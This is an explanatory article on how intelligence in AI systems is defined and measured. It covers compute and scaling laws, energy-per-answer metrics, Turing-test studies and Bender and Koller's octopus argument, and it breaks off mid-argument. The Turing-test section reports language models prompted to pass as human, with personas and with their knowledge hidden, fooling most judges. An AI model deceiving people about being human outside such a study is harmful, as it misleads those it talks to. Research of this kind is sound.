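# How to define and measure intelligence in AI systems: capability scores and the fidelity of internal representations

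## What is in dispute when people ask how intelligent an AI system is?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to perform tasks that require intelligence when people do them. People have long disagreed about how intelligent the machines themselves are. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and has to tell which is which. Researchers could run such a test without agreeing on a definition of intelligence, and they have never agreed on one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a survey from about two decades ago that listed more than seventy definitions.

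Most of the current debate concerns large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a passage. The two main labels in this debate are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do, and superintelligence, which means one that far surpasses them. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that breadth of ability is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

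### Definition, indicator and measure

Asking how intelligent a system is raises three questions: what intelligence is (a definition), what would show that a system has it (an indicator), and how to quantify that evidence (a measure). A critic can accept the answer to any one of these and reject the answer to the next. For example, someone might define mathematical ability as the power to find and prove new results, treat a system's success on problems it has not seen before as an indicator of that ability, and measure it as the percentage of 200 competition problems the system gets right.

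*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes finer distinctions, using a scheme from the social sciences. It separates the loose background concept from the "systematised" concept, the exact version a researcher adopts for a purpose, and the instrument from the measurements it produces. In AI the usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark directly records capability, meaning what a system can do, as shown by its success on tasks. Whether the score also records intelligence is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

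Psychologists faced this problem first and, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), developed formal checks of construct validity for qualities such as personality that nobody can verify directly. Intelligence is another such quality. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) describes an indirect method that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl laid out in 1955. Researchers start from a theory of what the quality should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be, then check whether the scores fit the theory. Without the theory, agreement among tests proves little. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that several indicators can agree because they share a bias. It also warns that the choice and weighting of the parts of a composite score determine what the total represents, and more data cannot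 settle that choice.

### Five accounts of intelligence

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the simplest account in *Three Observations*, where he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", meaning mainly computing power and data. By this account, every tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by about the same amount.

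Others judge intelligence by fluency in language. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of requests.

On a third account, intelligence is success across many tasks. Chen and colleagues defended this account in *Nature*, arguing that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence on a series of increasingly demanding performance tests. Subasioglu and Subasioglu report and dispute this argument in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard and scores AI systems against it from 0 to 100%.

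François Chollet, the computer scientist who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. He rejects accumulated skill as a measure of intelligence.

On the last account, a system is intelligent to the extent that its internal representations are faithful to the world. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a small-scale internal model of external reality, on which they can try out actions before taking them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses his idea alongside the view of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, that current types of language models lack such a model in principle.

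These five accounts address more than one question. Altman presents his formula as an observation about the economics of AI, and read that way, it relates resources to intelligence without defining intelligence. Chollet offers a definition. Subasioglu and Subasioglu suspect that many rival definitions use the same word to answer different questions. For example, they distinguish "human-level" intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from "human-like" intelligence, which means thinking in the way people do. A system could have either without the other.

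Some of the accounts also fit together. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) treats capability and efficiency as two separate scales and useful internal structure as the thing that mediates between them. Its formula for capability is worth having, because it exposes a choice that a plain score hides:

A(π; μ) = E<sub>e∼μ</sub>[S<sub>e</sub>(π)]

Here π is the system, e is one environment or kind of task, and S<sub>e</sub>(π) is the probability that the system succeeds there. μ is a list of environments with a weight for each, and E takes the weighted average. The mathematics does not determine μ, so whoever builds the test has to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

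*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) proposes that a good definition should be testable with the resources researchers have, and that a system that does better on the test should also tend to do better in similar real-world conditions. Both requirements are sensible, but the second is about performance, so it favors definitions based on performance over those based on internal structure. A structural definition can meet it only where differences in structure eventually affect what the system does.

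### What a language model learns, and what goes on inside it

Judging claims about a model's inner structure requires a rough picture of how it works. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. A language model's software first cuts text into tokens, the units of text or data that the model reads and predicts. A token may be a short word or a piece of a longer one. The software turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers according to its weights and passes new lists to the next. The final output is the probability, for each token in the vocabulary, that it comes next.

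During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and calculates a penalty. The usual penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The average penalty is called the loss. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody enters the rules of grammar or the capitals of Europe; if the network learns them, it is because they improved its predictions. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specific dataset, for instance to make a text predictor answer questions helpfully.

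A network's weights are fixed after training, but its internal activity, the lists of numbers passed between layers, changes with every input. Researchers can record this activity as a model processes, for example, the transcript of a board game, and check whether the activity after each move reveals where the pieces are. They can also overwrite some of the numbers and see how this affects the model's next prediction.

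A representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something and is used as standing for it. Activity that carries information about the board may not meet this definition. A researcher may train a small predictor, or probe, to read the position of a piece from the activity. Wu argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) that if the probe succeeds, this shows the information is recoverable, but that more evidence is needed to conclude that the system's own processing uses it.

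The state of an environment is everything about it that matters for what can happen next, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game and whose turn it is. A world model is an internal structure that tracks the state and how it changes. Usage of the term "world model" varies a good deal, and *WorldFoundry* (2026) says the field has no precise, shared definition. That paper divides a world model's job into inferring the state from observations and simulating what follows.

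### Five towns on a road

A toy example shows how the accounts differ. Five towns lie along a straight road, at 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 km from its start. One system stores the ten distances between pairs of towns in a table and looks up each answer. The other stores the five positions, which amount to a map, and subtracts one from another to find a distance. Both return 5 km for the distance between the second and fourth towns. They give the same answers for all ten pairs, so no test of these distances can distinguish them.

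Now someone builds a sixth town at 8 km. The table needs five new entries, while the map needs only one new number, from which subtraction gives all five distances (8, 7, 5, 2 and 2 km). The difference grows with the number of towns. For a hundred towns, the table has 4,950 entries and the map has 100 numbers.

The two systems are equal on the fluency account if they phrase their answers alike, and equal on the account of success across tasks if the tasks concern only the original five towns. Changing μ can break the tie. Suppose μ gives half the weight to the old questions and half to questions about the sixth town, and each system has received only one new number, which is the sixth town's position for the map system and its distance from the first town for the table system. The map system then scores 100%, while the table system answers all the old questions and one in five of the new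 ones, for a score of 60%.

On the resource account, the ranking depends on which resource one counts. The table takes up more storage, so it ranks higher by that measure even though it is the clumsier system, while the map does more arithmetic per answer. The map ranks higher on efficient learning because it needs a fifth of the new information. It also ranks higher on faithful representation. On the road, the distances from the second town to the third and from the third to the fourth must add up to the distance from the second to the fourth. The map guarantees this by placing the towns on a line, whereas the table satisfies it only because every entry happens to be right.

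The difference between the map and the table shows when one stored number is changed. Moving the third town from 3 to 4 km on the map changes four answers together, and the answers still describe a possible road. If the table's entry for the second and third towns is changed from 2 to 3 km, only that answer changes. That stretch and the adjoining one now add up to 6 km, but the table still gives 5 km for the two combined. Reading the stored numbers would not reveal this difference, because the table also contains the positions, as its entries for distances from the first town.

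A system can have a good map without being good at learning. Wu describes two systems that hold the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, so they give the same answer to every question about it. Both then receive reports on a new environment that cover all fifteen possible connections. One writes a new map, while the other keeps the old one because it has no way to replace it. The two systems represent the first environment with equal fidelity but differ in their ability to learn. Likewise, the map system in the five-towns case benefits from its format only if it has a way to enter the sixth position.

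### Why the choice matters

Late in 2026 several prominent people said that machine intelligence had reached or passed the human level. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. The measure was also unsettled, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies tools, memory and instructions.

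The dispute intensified on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been unproven since 1859. Alpöge released the proof as code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that four separate machine checks of the proof's 175,187 files finished without errors. Human understanding of the proof lags behind these checks. Rubinstein's working guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),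 that no human yet fully understands the proof.

Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, in a post that named no model and gave no specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes. LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, even though developers have billions of hours of driving data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. In replies that NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes, some readers objected that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. The first objection is serious for any account of intelligence based on learning efficiency, because the comparison depends on what counts as practice. According to Infobae's *Un matemático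 de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026), LeCun also wrote that progress in areas where results can be checked automatically does not carry over to tasks that require experiments in the real world.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew the opposite lesson from the proof. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his view that a lack of intelligence no longer holds the models back, and that they still need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". This treats intelligence as a single quantity, shown by the hardest problem solved, and counts everything the models still lack as something else. On Chollet's account this is wrong, because picking up the know-how of an unfamiliar field from little experience is what he calls intelligence. Both sides can therefore accept the whole proof and still disagree about whether what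 the models lack is intelligence.

Aguilera Briones tested this dependence on definitions more systematically. He used several families of definition to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, drawing on evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the performance-based family supported the claim. The psychometric and skill-acquisition families did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He selected and scored the definitions by himself, and the systems have since improved, so the individual verdicts may not last. Even if they change, a definition based on task counts and one based on learning effort can still give different results for any system.

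Contracts have depended on how intelligent an AI system is judged to be. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, an independent expert panel was to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that this left open how the panel would decide. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite a report of a different criterion in the two companies' dealings, under which AGI is reached when OpenAI's systems generate more than 100 billion dollars in profits.

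## Do computing power and speed measure intelligence?

Sam Altman's formula, from his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, covers three resources: the computing power (compute) used to train a model, the training data, and the compute used to run the finished model. He added that spending more money on these appears to bring "continuous and predictable gains", with no limit so far.

The formula cannot define intelligence, because it would assign the same intelligence to a model trained on good books and to one trained on the same quantity of random letters. It can still be a prediction, but testing it requires some other measure of intelligence. The scaling laws that Altman cites use the loss. They are equations, fitted to the results of many training runs, that describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow.

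### The scaling law behind the claim

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text can't be predicted with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

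The team tested its conclusions by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and training it on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers the equation gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, which comes to 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> for Chinchilla. The team found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so the best use of ten times the compute is to multiply each by √10, or about 3.16. That makes 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and

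L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

The geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Two further tenfold increases bring the loss to 1.81 and then 1.78, so each increase lowers it by less than the one before. But every tenfold increase removes a nearly constant share, about 29%, of the remaining loss above E. Altman's logarithm therefore follows from the law only if intelligence is measured by the logarithm of the loss above E, and the law provides no reason to choose that measure.

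That distance is also uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the published constants fit them badly. One cause was the rounding of β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The other, which the original team confirmed, was that the fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, E is 1.82 and the two losses above become 1.97 and 1.92, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.05 instead of 0.07. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits 217 of the smaller runs and estimates E at 1.89 or 1.91, depending on the fitting method. Including the originally published value, the estimates of E differ by up to 0.22, about three times the original 0.07 reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in compute.

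The approach is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), but it has competitors. On one large collection of training runs, the equation in *Skaling* (2026) roughly halved the prediction error within the range of the fitted data. Far outside that range, where developers of the largest models most need forecasts, the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.32.

### What a lower loss shows about ability

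Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.0005. Slightly better guesses about common words and punctuation could lower the loss a hundred times as much.

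Chinchilla can be compared directly with an earlier model, Gopher, because both used the same amount of training compute. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as many tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of a large collection of test texts, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. On average, then, the better predictor was the more capable model. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, even though it was better at predicting a collection of mathematical text. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have included more of the test texts, which would make its loss misleadingly low.

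The comparison shows that training compute alone does not measure ability, since the two models used equal amounts of it but differed in ability. It does not refute Altman's formula, which also includes data.

### Where computing power and ability part

Some evidence supports the formula. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a post on a personal blog, derives a trend of benchmark results against compute from eight Llama 3 models. Meta released them within eight months of one another, so improvements in method had little time to affect the results. The post then extends the trend to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. GPT-4.5's results were on or above the trend.

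Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it did better at coding, search and other useful tasks. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, attributes this to new post-training methods, applied after pre-training, that teach a model to reason at length before it answers. It estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance about tenfold. In Epoch's example, a developer who would have spent 200 million dollars on pre-training and 2 million on post-training can get the same result by spending 20 million on pre-training and 2 million on post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

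Other models fit the same pattern as GPT-5. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, and some models that used more did not clearly beat them. Epoch analyst Josh You, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI itself considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

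A defender of the formula could reply that Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run, and that Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 in total, once experiments are included. They could also reply that a model that reasons at length uses more compute each time it runs, which Altman also counts. Both replies are fair, but they make the formula hard to test. It sets no relative weights for the compute used in training, experiments and running the model, so almost any result can be made to fit by counting more of one of them.

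The larger difficulty is that better methods reach the same performance with less compute, a gain called algorithmic efficiency. Altman's essay says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites a similar estimate. These price estimates also reflect cheaper chips and commercial decisions, so the saving from better methods alone must be smaller. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that capabilities in the leading models are likely to be widely available within a year, some of them in models that run on a personal computer. If a fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year, nobody can judge a model's ability from its budget without also knowing when and how its developers spent the money.

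### Tokens per second and intelligence per watt

Other measures rate a finished model by its speed or energy efficiency. Throughput is the number of tokens a system produces per second. "Tokens per watt" is shorthand for tokens per second per watt, which is the same as tokens per joule. *Photons = Tokens* puts the energy used per output token at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, so one watt-hour produces between 500 and 10,000 tokens.

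Figures for computing power and speed describe the installation running a model more than the model itself. *Token Arena* (2026), which compares commercial services that run the same models, recorded 2,988 tokens per second for the open model gpt-oss-120B on one company's specialised chips. It estimates that the energy used per correct answer from that model differs by a factor of 6.2 between the best and worst services. Neither number is much of an indicator of intelligence, since a machine could produce meaningless text at the same rate.

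Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measure correct answers instead of tokens, defining intelligence per watt as average accuracy divided by average power. For 2023, 2024 and 2025, they paired each year's best model that could run on local hardware with that year's best local chip, and found that intelligence per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 over the two years. The share of questions answered successfully, which is the only part of the measure that concerns what the models could do, rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1. Dividing accuracy by the reported intelligence per watt shows that power fell from about 293 to 171 watts, a factor of 1.7.

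Power also leaves out time. Suppose two systems each get 70% of questions right, one drawing 140 watts for 10 seconds and the other 280 watts for 2 seconds. The first has twice the accuracy per watt, but the second uses 560 joules instead of 1,400, so it has 2.5 times the accuracy per joule. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report both measures, and the gain per joule was 18-fold, mainly because newer chips finish sooner.

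Worse, ratios of this kind can reward failure. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates how much energy a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, needs for problems from a mathematics competition under different limits on answer length.

| Tokens allowed | Problems solved | Energy per problem | Percentage points per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | 89 J | 33.7 |
| 4,063 | 14% | 299 J | 46.8 |
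| 6,978 | 27% | 817 J | 33.1 |
| 9,510 | 38% | 1,472 J | 25.8 |

If the last column measured intelligence, a system that solved 3% of the problems would count as more intelligent than one that solved 38%. For this reason, Yang and Armour (2026) report score and energy separately in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*. They measured 86 models and checked, for each configuration, whether another scored at least as well using less energy. In their main comparison, this was true of 61 out of 82 configurations. In one case, a Granite model that reasoned before answering scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours, while a Gemma model that answered directly scored 79.5 and used 49. Energy is only a proxy for the compute used to run a model, but the Granite model used about 27 times as much energy and scored lower, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that using more compute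 to answer measures intelligence.

### Whether speed should count

The argument for counting speed is that most problems have a deadline. If an exam gives a slow machine time for 2,048 tokens, a machine 4.6 times as fast has time for 9,510. In the table above, that difference raises the share of problems the same model solves from 3% to 38%. Similarly, a driver who took ten seconds to recognise a child in the road could not drive safely, however reliable the recognition was. The capability formula in the previous section treats a deadline as part of the environment e, so a system that misses the deadline fails in that environment.

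The reply is that speed is a resource, like memory or money, and that competence is what a system does with its resources. If both machines in the example are given enough time to write 9,510 tokens, both solve 38%. Speed also doesn't help a system that has no way to find the answer. If the table of distances between five towns worked a million times faster, it would still not contain the distance to a sixth.

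Both arguments hold, because they answer different questions. Speed affects how much a system can get done, so it belongs in any assessment of the system's usefulness or danger. But it is a poor measure of how good the system is at the task itself. How well a system turns extra time into correct answers does depend on the model, and Yang and Armour found large differences. Letting a model reason raised its energy use about 3.7 times on average, but the gain in score varied strongly between model families. Testers can show this by reporting scores at several time or token limits, as the table does, because a single score would mix speed with skill at the task.

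### Useful structure and its physical cost

One proposal keeps the physical cost but changes what stands above it in the ratio. An earlier measure, in *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), relates power to a score for task performance. Boris Djordjevic, the founder of a company that makes AI tools, objects in *Intelligence as Useful Structure* that such scores do not reveal whether anything inside the system deserves the credit. He defines intelligence as the capacity, under limited resources, to "acquire, compress, and deploy useful internal structure" in order to predict and control an environment. His measure of useful structure is

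C<sub>u</sub> = I(M<sub>t</sub>; Z<sup>V</sup><sub>t+τ</sub> | H<sub>t</sub>)

M<sub>t</sub> is the system's internal state at time t. Z<sup>V</sup><sub>t+τ</sub> stands for the facts about the environment, a time τ later, that matter for the system's goals. H<sub>t</sub> is the raw record of what the system has observed and done. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means that only what the internal state adds to the raw record counts. Physical cost enters through a second quantity:

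I<sub>eff</sub> = ΔC<sub>u</sub> / W<sub>diss</sub>

This is the useful structure gained during learning, divided by the energy that the learning turns into heat. The ratio measures only how efficiently a system learns, so it does not define intelligence. A trained model whose weights no longer change gains no useful structure, so its ratio is zero however capable it is. Djordjevic therefore wants the ratio reported alongside capability and useful structure. It resembles Chollet's account, with energy in place of experience.

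His example has three learners that each see two bits, but only the first bit determines the right action. One learner stores the first bit, one memorises all four combinations, and one stores the second bit. He measures energy use in units of the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit, about 2.87 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature.

| Learner | Useful bits | Cost | Efficiency | Accuracy in training | Capability in 1,000 varied environments |
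|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Memorises all cases | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Stores the irrelevant bit | 0 | 16 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 |

The third learner stores as much information as the first and uses as much energy, so neither quantity distinguishes them, but the proposal's C<sub>u</sub> does. C<sub>u</sub> does not distinguish the rule from the memorised table, because both carry one useful bit. Their difference in efficiency comes from assuming that the table needs three erasures per trial and the rule two, and their difference in capability appears only when the environments change.

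Applying the measure to a real model is harder. Someone has to choose the goals that determine which facts are useful, and Djordjevic acknowledges that no general method exists for estimating C<sub>u</sub>. He proposes training several networks on the same hardware and checking whether estimates of C<sub>u</sub> predict success on unfamiliar tasks better than parameter count or energy use does. He accepts that it would count against his theory if parameter count or energy use predicted success better.

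## Is fluent language evidence of intelligence?

A person talking to a chatbot sees only its sentences, not its energy use or internal states. *AI and its consequences for the written word* cites the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's line that what is dimly said is dimly thought, and notes that admirers of chatbots reverse it to conclude that what is clearly said must be clearly thought. This conclusion doesn't follow from Tegnér's line, though it may happen to be true.

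### Turing's test and what he claimed for it

In the first version of Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this criterion is separate from the figures often quoted from Turing's article. Those figures come from his prediction that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

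Turing granted that a machine might think but still fail his imitation game because it thinks so differently from a person, which means failure proves little. He argued that if judges cannot tell a machine from a person, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block later objected that a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in a vast store of prepared conversations.

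Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, gave each judge five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and then to decide which was the person. The 284 participants were psychology students and paid online volunteers, who took turns as the judge and the person being questioned. The programs were three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. ELIZA was included to check that the judges could spot a weak opponent.

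Every language model received a prompt saying that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. In some games the researchers added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the program for the human.

| Program | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
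| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges could not tell a program from a person, the program would win about half its games. With the persona, both models reached that level, and judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than the real person. A repeat with 15-minute conversations gave similar results. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the repeat used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. Llama won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

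### What the judges relied on

Turing imagined judges asking about chess, poetry and arithmetic, but the judges in the five-minute games made small talk 61% of the time and tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time. They most often cited the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation as the reason for their verdict. Lack of knowledge was one of the more accurate reasons for judging a witness to be human, so a model did better by hiding what it knew.

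The table gives a strong reason to doubt that the win rate measures intelligence. Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing its weights. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can write working programs and ELIZA can't add two numbers. Online participants who faced ELIZA picked out the person 73% of the time, only just above the 70% in Turing's prediction.

Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks cannot explain a pass, because the program has to seem more human than about half of the real people it competes against. But they too conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, specifically how well a witness fits the judge's expectations of people and machines. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Such expectations also explain why GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the real people. The judges noticed a difference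 between the witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Tests with a single witness do not let judges compare a machine with a human directly, so a pass is weaker evidence. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges thought GPT-4o was human in 77% of games and thought real people were human in 71%. *Who are you?* describes a much larger online game of two-minute chats with more than 1.5 million players. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

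Bergen suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human but are less able to work out what that takes. A later experiment weakens that suggestion. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that human players received and had it write its own role prompt. They expected it to fail because the game was in Finnish, which has relatively little training data and a wide gap between its formal and colloquial forms. In 36 games, 17 judges were right at the end, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

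Their score is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of games. It came to (17 − 16)/36 = 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so judges with a modest ability to spot the model could easily have produced the same result. The software also prompted the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

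Fluent language misled the Finnish judges more than any other clue. After each exchange they recorded a provisional verdict and the reason for it. Verdicts based on language, usually the use of colloquial Finnish, scored −0.35, while those based on memories, feelings and tastes scored 0.14.

Segersven and Henttonen interpret the test as measuring whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world, which ordinarily takes years of participation. They mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. On this view, dismissing a pass as mimicry underrates how much competence good conversation takes. That is a fair point about conversation, but it means a pass is evidence of one social skill rather than of intelligence in general.

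### Command of language and command of thought

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, explain why a system could be fluent without being intelligent. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) includes sounds, word formation, sentence structure and word meanings in formal competence. Functional competence draws on abilities that are not specific to language, such as formal reasoning and keeping track of a situation.

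The distinction rests on evidence that the two competences use different mechanisms in the human brain. People with aphasia have lost some of their ability to use language, usually through brain damage. *Large Language Models* (2023) notes that some people with aphasia can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and reason about what other people are thinking.

These cases show that a person can think well with damaged language, but it does not follow that a system can use language well without thinking well, which is what matters when judging a chatbot. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) adds that having separate mechanisms for language and thought in the adult brain does not mean the two developed separately, since language may shape thinking as a child grows. This objection matters for language models because they learn most of what they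 know from text.

The better evidence for fluency without thought came from the models themselves. In 2023, Mahowald and colleagues found that models were surprisingly good at formal competence, but that their functional competence was "spotty" and often needed specialised fine-tuning or external modules. This no longer describes the best systems. Bergen, quoted by UC San Diego, notes that AI can now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can. But functional competence covers many abilities, so no single figure measures how far the gap between the two has closed. Progress has been clearest where a program can check the answer, which is the limit LeCun pointed to.

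How the gap narrowed fits the 2023 analysis better than the narrowing itself does. Much of the improvement in reasoning came from post-training, and scores still depend heavily on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against treating next-token prediction, the training objective, as a full account of a deployed system. Such a system may also have tools, stored memory and a loop that feeds the results of its actions back to it, so the same base model can support very different systems.

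Fluency has lost most of its value as an indicator of intelligence. Models wrote well in 2023 and still do, while their success at mathematics and programming has changed enormously. These systems are all nearly equally fluent, so fluency cannot rank them.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more radical argument in 2020. They held that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning at all, however fluent it becomes. Their reasoning has three premises:

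1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between the expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. A system trained only on text receives the expressions and never the intentions.
3. Nothing can learn a relation between two things from examples of only one of them.

A thought experiment supports the third premise. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that is good at statistics, but knows nothing of English or life on land, taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in one speaker's place. It can manage small talk. Then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected the words with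 bears or sticks, so it has no way to devise useful advice.

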